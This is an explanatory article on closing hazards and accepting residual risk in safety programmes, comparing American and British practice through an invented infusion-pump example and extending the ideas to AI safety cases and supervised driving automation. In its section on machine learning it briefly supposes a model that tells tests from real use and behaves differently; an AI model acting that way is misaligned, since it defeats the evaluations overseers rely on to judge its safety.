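# Closing hazards and accepting residual risk in safety programmes

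## What do closing a hazard and accepting residual risk mean?

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a corroded pipe or a keypad on which a decimal point is easy to miss. Organisations that build or run dangerous things keep a hazard log, an up-to-date record of known hazards and the decisions made about each. For every entry, they look for mitigations, which make the accident less likely or less severe. Some risk, called residual risk, usually remains. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then does so, and the entry is closed, meaning that it needs no further action for now.

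The American form of this practice is military. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) called for contractors to run a formal safety programme that found hazards early and eliminated or controlled them. Its descendant, the department's *System Safety* (2012), is usually called MIL-STD-882E.

In Britain, the test for accepting residual risk comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. Regulators still require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. They also came to expect operators of hazardous plant to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This expectation spread to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

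The two traditions have since mixed. In 2014 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommended that infusion pump makers submit a safety case, and its guidance cites the British defence standard in a footnote.

### One hazard from entry to closure

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient at a rate a nurse types in. In an invented example, an engineer notices while a pump is still being designed that if the decimal-point key fails to register, 6.8 millilitres an hour becomes 68.

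*Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) quotes a report of a real incident in which a pump ran at exactly those wrong figures and the patient died the next day. The keypad needed more force for the decimal point than for a digit, and it gave no feedback when the point failed to register.

The engineer opens a log entry. The hazard is that the pump can run at ten times the prescribed rate, and the accident is the overdose. Separating the two helps because one hazard can have many causes and lead to more than one accident. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) therefore calls for a log that links hazards, accidents and controls. The causes of a wrong dose listed in the FDA guidance include a stuck key, a key the nurse presses twice and a fault in the electronics that should prevent one press from registering as two.

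Suppose the team then rates the hazard on the American military scale. Severity is easy to rate, since an overdose can kill and any possible death counts as "catastrophic", but probability is much harder. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports that observers checked 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts against the medication orders. They found errors in 231 and judged 23 of those potentially harmful, but none likely to cause long-term harm. A survey of that size can easily miss a rare lethal error.

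Incident reports catch the rare slips but can't show how often they happen. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, reviewed 601 medication-error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Twenty-one concerned a wrong infusion rate, and in five of those a decimal error had produced a tenfold rate. These reports prove that the accident's first step happens, but staff file them voluntarily, and they don't include a count of all the infusions that went right.

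The invented team judges the probability to be "occasional", which for a whole fleet of pumps means that the accident will happen several times. A risk matrix is a grid that converts a severity and a probability into one risk level. On the American matrix, this severity and probability give a risk level of "high".

To mitigate the hazard, the team redesigns the decimal key and adds a drug library, a stored table of dose limits for each drug. The team chooses hard limits, which block any rate outside them, rather than soft limits, which produce a warning that the nurse can override. It also gives each measure an owner, as the UK Ministry of Defence procedure advises. The software lead is responsible for the limits, and the hospital pharmacy is responsible for keeping the table up to date.

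Testers then confirm that the finished software contains the limits, and they enter wrong rates to see what happens. Kuitunen and colleagues ran a similar test on real pumps before putting soft limits into use, programming doses for two imaginary babies. All 32 tenfold errors set off an alert, but only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors did. This is a good result for an entry about tenfold doses, though the smaller errors need their own entry.

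After the tests, the hypothetical team re-rates the probability as "remote", which lowers the risk level from "high" to "serious". The severity rating stays the same because an overdose would still be as deadly as before.

The entry now goes to Joan Pike, the manufacturer's medical director and its acceptance authority for risks at this level. She reads the evidence and signs a statement that identifies the pump, its software version, the remaining risk and her reasons for accepting it. This step is called risk acceptance, which means a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to expose people to a stated residual risk. The log's administrator then changes the entry's status from open to closed.

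### Four judgements behind one word

Marking the pump's entry "closed" combines four separate judgements: the planned work is done, the work was effective, the remaining risk is low enough, and someone entitled to accept that risk has accepted it. People often treat these as one judgement, understandably, because all four are true when things go well. But any of the first three can be true when the next is not.

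Suppose the team had chosen soft limits, installed the software on every pump and ticked off every item on the work plan. The limits might still not stop a tenfold dose. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions and found that clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. The study comes from staff of the pump maker Baxter, covers a single pump platform between 2014 and 2020, and cannot show which overrides were mistakes. Many were probably right, since a sensible change of dose can also trip a limit. Even so, a warning that users override so often gives little protection. The American standard requires programmes both to verify that a mitigation is in place and to validate that it works.

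Hard limits work better because nobody can override them. But they apply only to infusions that use the drug library, and in the same data about 4% of infusions ran in "basic mode", which bypasses it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the fleet delivers 10 million infusions a year, with one tenfold slip in every 100,000, or 100 slips a year. If slips are equally common in both modes and the limits stop every slip in infusions that use the library, 96 are stopped and 4 get through.

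The mitigation was effective by any ordinary standard, since it cut the slips that reach patients by a factor of 25. Testing the pump cannot settle whether four possible deaths a year is low enough, because that depends on what patients gain from the pump and on the burden of reducing the risk further, for instance by removing basic mode. The acceptable number will not be zero. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), accepts in *ALARP "at a glance"* that harm will sometimes occur even where a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

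Now suppose the remaining risk is well within the company's own limits. The software lead works this out correctly, then marks the entry closed herself. Only the fourth judgement fails, because estimating a risk is different from deciding to expose other people to it, and the company gave that decision to Pike. The American standard requires the appropriate authority to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022) likewise requires review at the right management level, for each risk and for the system's risks taken together.

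The two ministries part ways on how the third judgement relates to the fourth. In the American standard, "acceptable risk" is whatever risk the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Read literally, the signature makes the risk acceptable. The British procedure puts two questions first, and both need a yes before anyone signs. Has the project done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk? And is the risk now either broadly acceptable, or tolerable and ALARP? (A tolerable risk is one that people will live with for a benefit, provided it is properly controlled.)

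The two approaches also differ on cost. American programmes reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", whereas the British procedure rules out a tight project budget as a justification. The American wording makes it clearer that a person is making a choice. The British order seems more useful to a later reviewer, who can ask whether Pike's answers were right as well as whether she had the authority to give them.

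Acceptance can also come before the other three, so a signature is poor evidence that the work is finished. A prototype pump might go into a supervised trial before its limits are finished, provided someone with the authority to do so accepts the higher risk for the length of the trial. The American standard's term for this is "event risk", and under that standard one system may need several such acceptances over its life. In British practice, an entry normally stays open until the project has confirmed that all the mitigation work is complete, but rare military exceptions are allowed under strict guidelines.

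### Closing a hazard and eliminating it

Closing a hazard is a decision about its entry in the log and does not mean that the hazard has been eliminated from the machine. After closure, the invented pump can still run at 68 millilitres an hour if a nurse in basic mode misses the decimal point.

The American scale reserves a separate probability level, "eliminated", for accidents that can no longer happen. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot justify that level. Someone could still mistype the rate while the pump has a keypad and a basic mode, so eliminating that hazard would require a different kind of pump. The FDA describes one kind that uses a constant force to push fluid through a narrow tube. The tube fixes the flow, so there is no rate to type. However, nurses cannot adjust the rate either, and someone could still load the drug at ten times the right concentration, which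 is a separate hazard and needs its own entry.

People can easily fix one cause of a hazard and wrongly believe that the hazard is gone. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes an insulin-pump app that dropped the decimal point if the user typed it first, so ".2" became 2 units. The maker had reports of two injuries and released corrected software in December 2023.

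In May 2025 Insulet recalled its iPhone app because it did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). It recalled the iPhone app again that September, in an FDA entry with the same title, because holding down an entry field to magnify it while pressing a number could duplicate the digit, turning a 2 into 22. If a hazard log had an entry for the Android decimal fault, the update may well have eliminated that hazard. An entry for the broader hazard, "the app can command a dose far above the one intended", could at best have been closed, because other faults could still cause it.

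The Americans tried to drop the idea of a "closed" hazard because the word suggests more than it means. The 2012 revision of their standard removed the term "residual mishap risk", and *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the new definitions (Rodriguez, 2012), gives two reasons. Since 2007, defence policy had required risk acceptance before every exposure to a known hazard, while the old concept required it only once. The old concept also encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and then stop looking for further reductions. Britain kept the word "closed" and guards against the same habit in the hazard log, where staff may close an entry with a written justification but should not delete it.

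### Why the same words turn up in AI

Some AI developers meet this vocabulary because they sell to armed forces. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to American defence purchasing, programmes must assess the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomy within the ordinary system safety process. In civilian law, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level they judge acceptable. Developers have also begun to use "safety case" for the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

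The borrowing makes sense because developers face the same kind of decision. A developer can make a model's failures rarer but does not know how to design all of them out, so with each release somebody accepts some residual risk, whether or not anyone records it.

These terms are easier to apply to new kinds of system than the measurements behind them. Even for conventional software, the American standard states that nobody can derive a probability of failure from historical data. It instead bases the required depth of analysis on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Skipping that analysis counts as a risk. Where the top level of analysis is required but not done, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as "high", and its manager must either fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

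An AI system that controlled potentially lethal equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene, would belong at that top level. The analysis required there includes the software's design and code. But a large model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers learned in training, so reading its code would reveal little about what it will do.

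## What evidence should close a hazard?

British defence projects keep a hazard open until they have confirmed that all its mitigation work is complete, even if most of it is finished and there is a firm plan for the rest. Until then, the UK Ministry of Defence treats any claim that the risk is ALARP as provisional.

The rule exists largely because engineers find many hazards early in a design, before some of the measures that will control them can exist. The ministry gives the example of an operating procedure, which might not be written until long after the hazard was first raised. Mitigations also belong to different organisations. The main contractor may own a design change, while a training authority owns a topic in the maintenance course. The ministry therefore gives no hazard a single owner, apart from the person with overall delegated authority, and an entry can't close until the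 slowest contributor has finished.

In the invented pump project, the software lead might finish the dose limits in March while the hospital pharmacy needs until September to check its table of doses. The entry stays open all summer, and any report from the log in those months should list the limits as in place and the table as planned. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a page in the ministry's online safety guidance, suggests a status field that separates entries awaiting confirmation of their mitigations from those whose risk is ALARP. The pump's entry would show "awaiting confirmation" until the pharmacy reported back.

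Staff then write down the ALARP argument, cite the evidence and close the entry. If a hazard turns out not to matter, they mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and record why, but keep the entry. The log may come up in legal proceedings, and engineers on a later, similar project may want to consult it. If staff deleted the entry, readers also couldn't tell whether someone had considered and dismissed the hazard or nobody had thought of it.

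UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022), which a group of signalling companies keeps for the European train control system, shows what recorded reasons can look like. In March 2012 its editors closed hazard H0035 for one version of the system's specification, citing a numbered change request. They closed H0036 because a different change request was rejected. They added H0040 without a solution in November 2011, marked it "concluded" the next March, then updated it and concluded it again in April. They deleted one entry, H0045, 17 days after adding it with no content. Probably nothing of value was lost, but the revision history doesn't indicate what the hazard was.

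Under the British rule, a project should not put equipment into service, or even into a trial where it could be dangerous, until someone has formally declared every risk ALARP. Unfinished mitigations can therefore keep equipment out of use. In rare military cases, a project may declare ALARP with mitigations outstanding, but it must follow "strict guidelines" that the procedure does not specify.

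One defence of the exception is that the time available limits what people can reasonably do. If troops need a vehicle next week and its training course will take three months to write, a temporary speed limit may be all that anyone can put in place by then. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any unfinished job with a deadline, so the guidelines matter a great deal.

### Checking that a mitigation exists and that it works

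"Complete" can mean that a mitigation is in place or that it works, so the American military standard requires programmes to verify the first and validate the second. They may use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection for either check, and they record the results in their hazard tracking systems.

Verifying the pump's hard limits is fairly easy. An inspector confirms that each pump on the ward has the right software version and dose table. Validating the limits means showing that they stop tenfold doses when nurses use the pump as they ordinarily do. An engineer who tests at a bench and always picks the drug from the library would get a perfect result without ever testing an infusion in basic mode. Some of the validation evidence therefore has to come from the conditions of use. Mitigations that depend on people, such as warnings, are especially hard to validate.

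A mitigation that works can also create a new hazard. A hard limit that stops a mistyped dose will also stop an unusually large dose that a doctor intended, perhaps in an emergency. A test showing that the limit works helps to close the entry for mistyped doses, but it is also a reason to open one for intended doses that get blocked.

Machine learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is a collection of examples they use to compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. A good score on it is weak evidence of safety, because the engineers chose the model partly for doing well on those examples.

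### Railways and hospital software

Under the European railway standard, EN 50126, hazard records are also maintained throughout a system's life. The standard's first part dates from 2017, and EVS's *Railway Applications* (2024), the Estonian edition, includes a 2024 amendment. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, considers the standard current best practice, and the CRR's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record* (2021) shows broadly what a railway has to produce. Each entry needs a risk owner, a status, and references to evidence such as calculations, test reports or an independent assessment. Where the railway estimates the risk itself, it records the likelihood and severity before and after the safety measures. An expert also reviews the whole record for completeness and plausibility, and the review goes to the regulator.

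In Ireland, a railway applicant must conclude the hazard record at each stage of approval, then maintain it for the life of the asset. A project therefore closes its hazards several times, once for each stage.

Abbott Risk Consulting's *iESM Volume 2 Issue 1.4* (2022), a handbook of good practice in railway safety, divides unfinished entries more finely than the British military does. An entry is "open" until people agree on an action, "resolved" while that action is unfinished, and "closed" when it is complete. Read strictly, that definition of "closed" lets a team close an entry before anyone has shown that the action worked. The handbook partly makes up for this by calling for the log to record whether the team has implemented and validated each measure.

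The handbook is stricter about mitigations that someone else must carry out. For example, a supplier's train may be safe only if the operator inspects it at set intervals. The handbook calls this requirement an application condition. The supplier can close the condition only after the operator confirms that it understands the condition and accepts responsibility for it. Printing the condition in a manual is not enough. The handbook also tells suppliers to consider designing the condition out before passing it on.

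England's health service has separate standards for the two sides of such a handover, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) is the current edition of the manufacturers' standard, though a consultation on revising it ran until 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must keep clinical safety documentation, including a hazard log, and appoint a clinical safety officer. As in the American approach, they must also check both that each risk control is in place and that it is effective.

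The main difference from the Irish railway is who examines the evidence: the railway sends its record to a regulator as part of an application, whereas the software manufacturer's own safety officer oversees the clinical case. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups held in 2025, which consistently judged the present compliance arrangements insufficient and also found no adequate framework for organisations to work together. The lack of a framework matters for closure because a manufacturer may close a hazard by relying on something the hospital is supposed to do. The railway handbook's requirement for written acceptance seems the better rule.

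### Should a hazard ever close?

The American objection to closure is that it led programmes to stop looking for improvements. The objection is partly to the old standard's definition of "residual mishap risk" as the risk that remained after a team had implemented or exhausted all its mitigation techniques. Under that definition, a team that believed it had reached that point had nothing left to do.

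The 2012 revision replaced it with other terms, which Rodriguez sets out. "Initial risk" is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. "Event risk" applies to one configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as the prototype pump's supervised trial or a system's entry into service. "Target risk" is the level the programme manager plans to reach once all planned mitigations are working.

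If the pump's makers had used these terms, they would have recorded an initial risk of "high". The event risk would have been "high" for a ward trial before the dose limits were ready, and "serious" for the launch with limits. If the company had also planned to remove basic mode, and expected that to make a fatal overdose "improbable", the target risk would have been "medium". The gap between "serious" and "medium" would have stayed on the record after the launch, and somebody could have asked what had happened to the plan. Under the old vocabulary, the team could have called "serious" the residual risk and taken no further action.

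It is harder to say how often programmes did stop looking. In a short set of conference slides, Rodriguez asserts that they did, but gives no cases or figures. The practice of closing hazards outlived the policy change of March 2007, at least on paper. The Department of the Army's *DA PAM 385–16* (2008), a system safety guide issued 20 months after the change, has a section headed "Hazard closeout".

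There is still a good case for closing hazards. Attention is limited, and a log's status column helps people decide where to direct it. A safety committee with 300 open entries and a two-hour meeting has 24 seconds for each. If 280 are already closed, it has six minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough to ask whether a test was any good.

Open entries also create work. Under the railway handbook, every entry that is neither closed nor cancelled should have an action attached, so that hazards aren't neglected. If teams couldn't close entries, they would have to invent actions for hazards that need none. Abbott Risk Consulting also warns that trying for absolute safety can distort how an organisation spends its resources, and that knowing when to stop reducing a risk takes judgement. Money spent on a fifth safeguard for the decimal key can't be spent on the first safeguard against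 a wrong drug.

American and British programmes differ less in practice than in terminology. American programmes also stop at some point, because an authority can accept a risk without asking for further mitigation. British staff are supposed to update the log after an incident, a design change or new information, whatever the entry's status. Under the handbook, organisations that have met a target for reducing risk should keep the target under review and go lower if they can. Closure looks defensible as a decision to stop working on a hazard for now, but accidents have followed when people took it as permission to stop watching the hazard.

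### Software whose failure rate nobody can estimate

Everything so far assumes that a team can estimate how likely an accident is after mitigation, which it often can't do for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump's motor wears out by testing many motors. A software fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it.

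The American standard therefore sets the required level of work, from 1 (most demanding) to 5, based on severity and the software's degree of control.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: no chance to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: time for an independent safeguard or operator to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
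| Redundant: independent backups stand between the software and an accident | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on a response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of the software, and test it in depth for safety. Level 2 leaves out the code analysis, and level 3 leaves out the design analysis as well. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and level 5 requires no further safety work.

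Software that drives the pump's motor with no independent cut-off would be at level 1. Adding a separate flow sensor that can stop the motor would make the pump safer but leave the level unchanged, because an overdose can still kill. The team would need redundant, independent protection to reach level 2.

The risk recorded for skipped work is "high" at level 1, "serious" at level 2, "medium" at level 3 and "low" at level 4. Counting skipped work as a risk is sensible because it prevents a team from getting a better rating by not looking for problems.

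Completed tasks are still indirect evidence. Two teams can complete every task at level 1 and ship software with very different numbers of faults. The tasks show that people looked carefully where faults tend to be, but nobody can turn that into a failure rate.

### What a clean run of tests supports

An obvious alternative is to run the software many times and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve:

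(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

Those 3,000 successes are weak evidence for the imaginary fleet of pumps. The fleet delivers 10 million infusions a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a year. Testers would need about 7.5 million trials without a failure to support the earlier example's figure of four failures a year, or 1 in 2.5 million.

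If one of *n* trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 trials would support a bound of only about 1 in 630. If the team then fixes the fault, the repaired software is a new version, and the earlier trials count towards it only if the team can argue that the repair changed nothing else that matters.

The bound also assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that testers draw them from the mix of situations that will occur in use. If 4% of real infusions run in basic mode and none of the trials do, the result covers only the other 96%, however many trials there are.

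### Why machine learning strains both assumptions

Testing can be representative only if the system's use is known. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that it needlessly recommends a blood-pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Testers could at least define the patient population and sample its records, although patients at the next hospital might differ.

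A general-purpose model has no such population. Habli and colleagues define it as a model built without explicit consideration of the final system it will be part of. The same model may summarise contracts and answer questions about medicines, and a test set that represents one use will misrepresent the other. Habli and colleagues also criticise safety cases for the most advanced models because they examine what a model can do in isolation from any particular deployment. Such an assessment may show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it gives little basis for estimating how often harm will follow in a given clinic or office.

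Some users will also search for failures deliberately. A failure that occurs on one ordinary request in a million can occur every time for someone who has found the wording that triggers it. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two, test results would be misleading even if the test used a perfect sample of real requests.

A failure of independence is harder to notice. Suppose testers write 100 questions and have a program reword each one 30 times. They now have 3,000 trials, but if all the versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the testers have learned little more than they would from 100 trials. The bound is then closer to 3 in 100 than 1 in 1,000.

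Choosing among models by their test results also undermines the bound. If ten versions of a model each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on 1,000 trials, any one version has about a 37% chance of no failures. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten has no failures is about 99%. A developer who releases that version and quotes the 3/*n* bound would claim a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. That claim is true here, but the developer could have made it even if every version had been somewhat worse. A valid bound needs trials that played no part in the choice.

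Frequent updates make it harder to run fresh trials for each version. NHS England cites the move to short cycles of development and testing as one reason for reviewing its standards. It also cites AI, whose risks the present standards do not adequately address. With monthly updates, repeating the 7.5 million trials above for each version would mean running 250,000 a day.

A more promising approach is to close the hazard using evidence about something other than the model. Habli and colleagues argue for judging the whole system, including backups, monitoring and human oversight, though they note that oversight suffers where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI. Suppose a language model reads prescriptions and proposes rates to the pump, while separate, ordinary software enforces hard limits. If the table of limits covers 500 drugs, testers can try a rate just above the limit for each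 in an afternoon or two. Provided nothing can bypass the limits, the entry for tenfold doses can be closed largely on that evidence, whatever the model does. However, this works only for hazards that a simple limit can prevent, which excludes the model picking the wrong drug at a normal dose.

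## Can warnings and instructions close a hazard?

When no simple limit can prevent a hazard, teams often rely on people, by writing a warning, training the staff or asking someone to check. Safety engineers rank these measures last, though they are cheap and quick.

The American military standard's "order of precedence" ranks five steps from most to least effective. A team starts at the top and moves down only where a step is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough. Here are the five steps applied to the invented pump's tenfold dose.

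| Step | On the pump | What still depends on the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Push the drug through a narrow tube at constant force, with no rate to type | Nothing, for this hazard |
| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | Make the decimal key as easy to press as a digit | Typing the rate correctly |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | Hard limits that block a rate outside the table | Choosing the drug from the library |
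| 4. Provide warning devices | Soft limits that sound an alert | Choosing from the library, noticing the alert, believing it and correcting the rate |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A label reading "Check the decimal point", and a lesson on why | Remembering to check every time, and seeing the error |

The lower steps depend more on people noticing a problem and responding correctly. In the earlier example, the fleet had 100 tenfold slips a year, and hard limits let through only the four in basic mode. With soft limits, the other 96 would set off an alert. If nurses overrode those alerts as often as clinicians overrode soft-limit alerts in the study by Souza and colleagues, about 89 more overdoses would reach patients each year. Nurses would probably override far fewer, since a tenfold error looks more unusual than an ordinary change of dose. But even if they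 corrected nine in ten of the 96 slips, about 14 slips a year would get through instead of four.

The label is even weaker because nothing prompts the nurse to read it at the right moment. If a slip occurs once in every 100,000 infusions, staff who always followed the label would check 100,000 rates to catch one mistake.

The ranking is a guide to where to look first, but a particular measure can work better or worse than its rank suggests. For example, if hard limits block too many doses that doctors intend, nurses may switch to basic mode to get round them.

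The standard restricts the lower steps in two ways. For hazards in the two worst of its four severity classes, "catastrophic" and "critical", teams should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment to reduce the risk. And, as already mentioned, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can justify the level "eliminated".

Both rules are narrow. The first is a recommendation ("should") and leaves out step 4, so it would not apply to a pump whose only safeguard was a soft limit. Under the second, a team can still claim that training has lowered a probability from "occasional" to "remote". For some years, the European rules on medical devices appeared to forbid even that claim.

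### Taking credit for a label

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a shorter order of preference than the American one: inherent safety by design, then protective measures, then "information for safety". It counts alarms as protective measures, so unlike the American order, it does not separate soft limits from hard ones.

In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to how manufacturers could use this standard to show compliance with European law. The 2012 European edition did not change the standard's requirements but added annexes describing where they departed from the law. SIST's *Medical devices* (2012), the Slovenian publication of that edition, lists seven departures, the last of which concerns information given to users.

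The directive then in force required manufacturers to tell users about residual risk. The annex took residual risk to mean the risk left once all reduction is done, so telling users about it could not reduce it further. Manufacturers were therefore to claim no additional risk reduction for information given to users. Another of the seven points still required them to apply all three kinds of measure, including information for users, unless the extra ones would not improve safety.

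According to the certification body LRQA, a hazard's score should not fall if the only additional control is a label or a warning in the instructions. If the invented team printed "Check the decimal point" on every pump, it would still have to rate the overdose "occasional".

Notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices for the European market, and industry associations offered a way round this in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). The paper distinguishes instructions from disclosures. An instruction tells users what to do or avoid to prevent a dangerous situation, such as "Choose the drug from the library before typing a rate". A disclosure tells them what risk is left, such as "In basic mode, this pump does not limit the rate". The group held that, of the two, only an instruction may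 count as a mitigation. The Commission had not accepted the paper when the group issued it. LRQA had a representative on the group, so the firm was associated with both the strict reading and the lenient one.

The lenient reading has largely prevailed. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who also sat on the 2014 group, led the international working group that revised ISO 14971. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, written shortly before the new edition came out in 2019, he keeps information for safety as the third option and treats disclosure separately. He also reports no remaining conflict between the standard and the EU's newer medical device regulations. SIST withdrew the 2012 edition in April 2020.

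A manufacturer can therefore claim credit for an instruction again, but it must verify that the instruction works. That condition matters more than the distinction between instructions and disclosures, which answers the legal argument of 2012, because a label costs almost nothing and manufacturers will always be tempted to assume that it works. The 2014 paper told assessors to ask whether the manufacturer had demonstrated that its safety information was effective. A record of what nurses did with and without the label might demonstrate this, but a photograph of the label would not.

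### Noticing a warning and acting on it

Much of the experimental work on warnings concerns food and drink, where researchers can compare shoppers who see a label with shoppers who don't. *Sugary drink warnings*, a 2020 meta-analysis, covers 23 experiments and reports effects as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

Two of the experiments, with 1,840 participants, measured whether people noticed the labels. The effect was large (*d* = 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.12). Four experiments, with 1,407 participants, measured whether people bought or chose sugary drinks, and the effect was only −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a warning scored higher on noticing the label than about 80% of the comparison group, but scored lower on buying or choosing sugary drinks than only about 57% of that group.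 Both figures would be 50% if the warnings had no effect.

Results for alcohol are less encouraging and less reliable. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 review of reviews, includes one review that linked mandatory warnings to changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking. It rates that review's risk of bias as high.

Equipment warnings may well change nurses' behaviour more than these figures for shoppers suggest, because no nurse wants to give an overdose, whereas a shopper wants the drink and the harm is years away. Nurses also see the same label every day, however, which probably makes it less effective. As with shoppers, a manufacturer that tests a label and finds that users notice it, or even intend to follow it, has not yet shown that they will.

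Supervising a machine is harder than heeding a label, because people must stay alert through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits.

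America's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites that study in warning that drivers may see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also describes how drivers form this expectation by repeatedly watching the system handle a stretch of road and learning to trust it there. That experience works against an instruction to stay alert. In one study of everyday driving that the NTSB summarises, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 miles an hour.

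### What regulators found on the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators excluded 489 of the crashes, for example because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

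NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The 211 frontal crashes in the investigation killed 14 people.

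These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged, so the monitoring had worked as designed, but they were not watching the road. NHTSA concluded that the controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and that the resulting "critical safety gap" led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

Crash files cannot show how many attentive drivers took over in time, so these figures don't give a failure rate for supervision. Tesla's data also had gaps, because its cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. Even without a rate, the finding shows that the mitigation has failed repeatedly in the same way, which is enough reason not to treat "the driver will be watching" as a completed control.

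Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode was on. The remedy mostly improved step 4 of the American order. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA ran tests with the cabin camera covered, testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

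The problem has not gone away. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. We can't tell from videos how common this is.

The problem may not be limited to how Tesla monitored its drivers. Ford's BlueCruise system tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, but the NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords running it hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour, killing three people.

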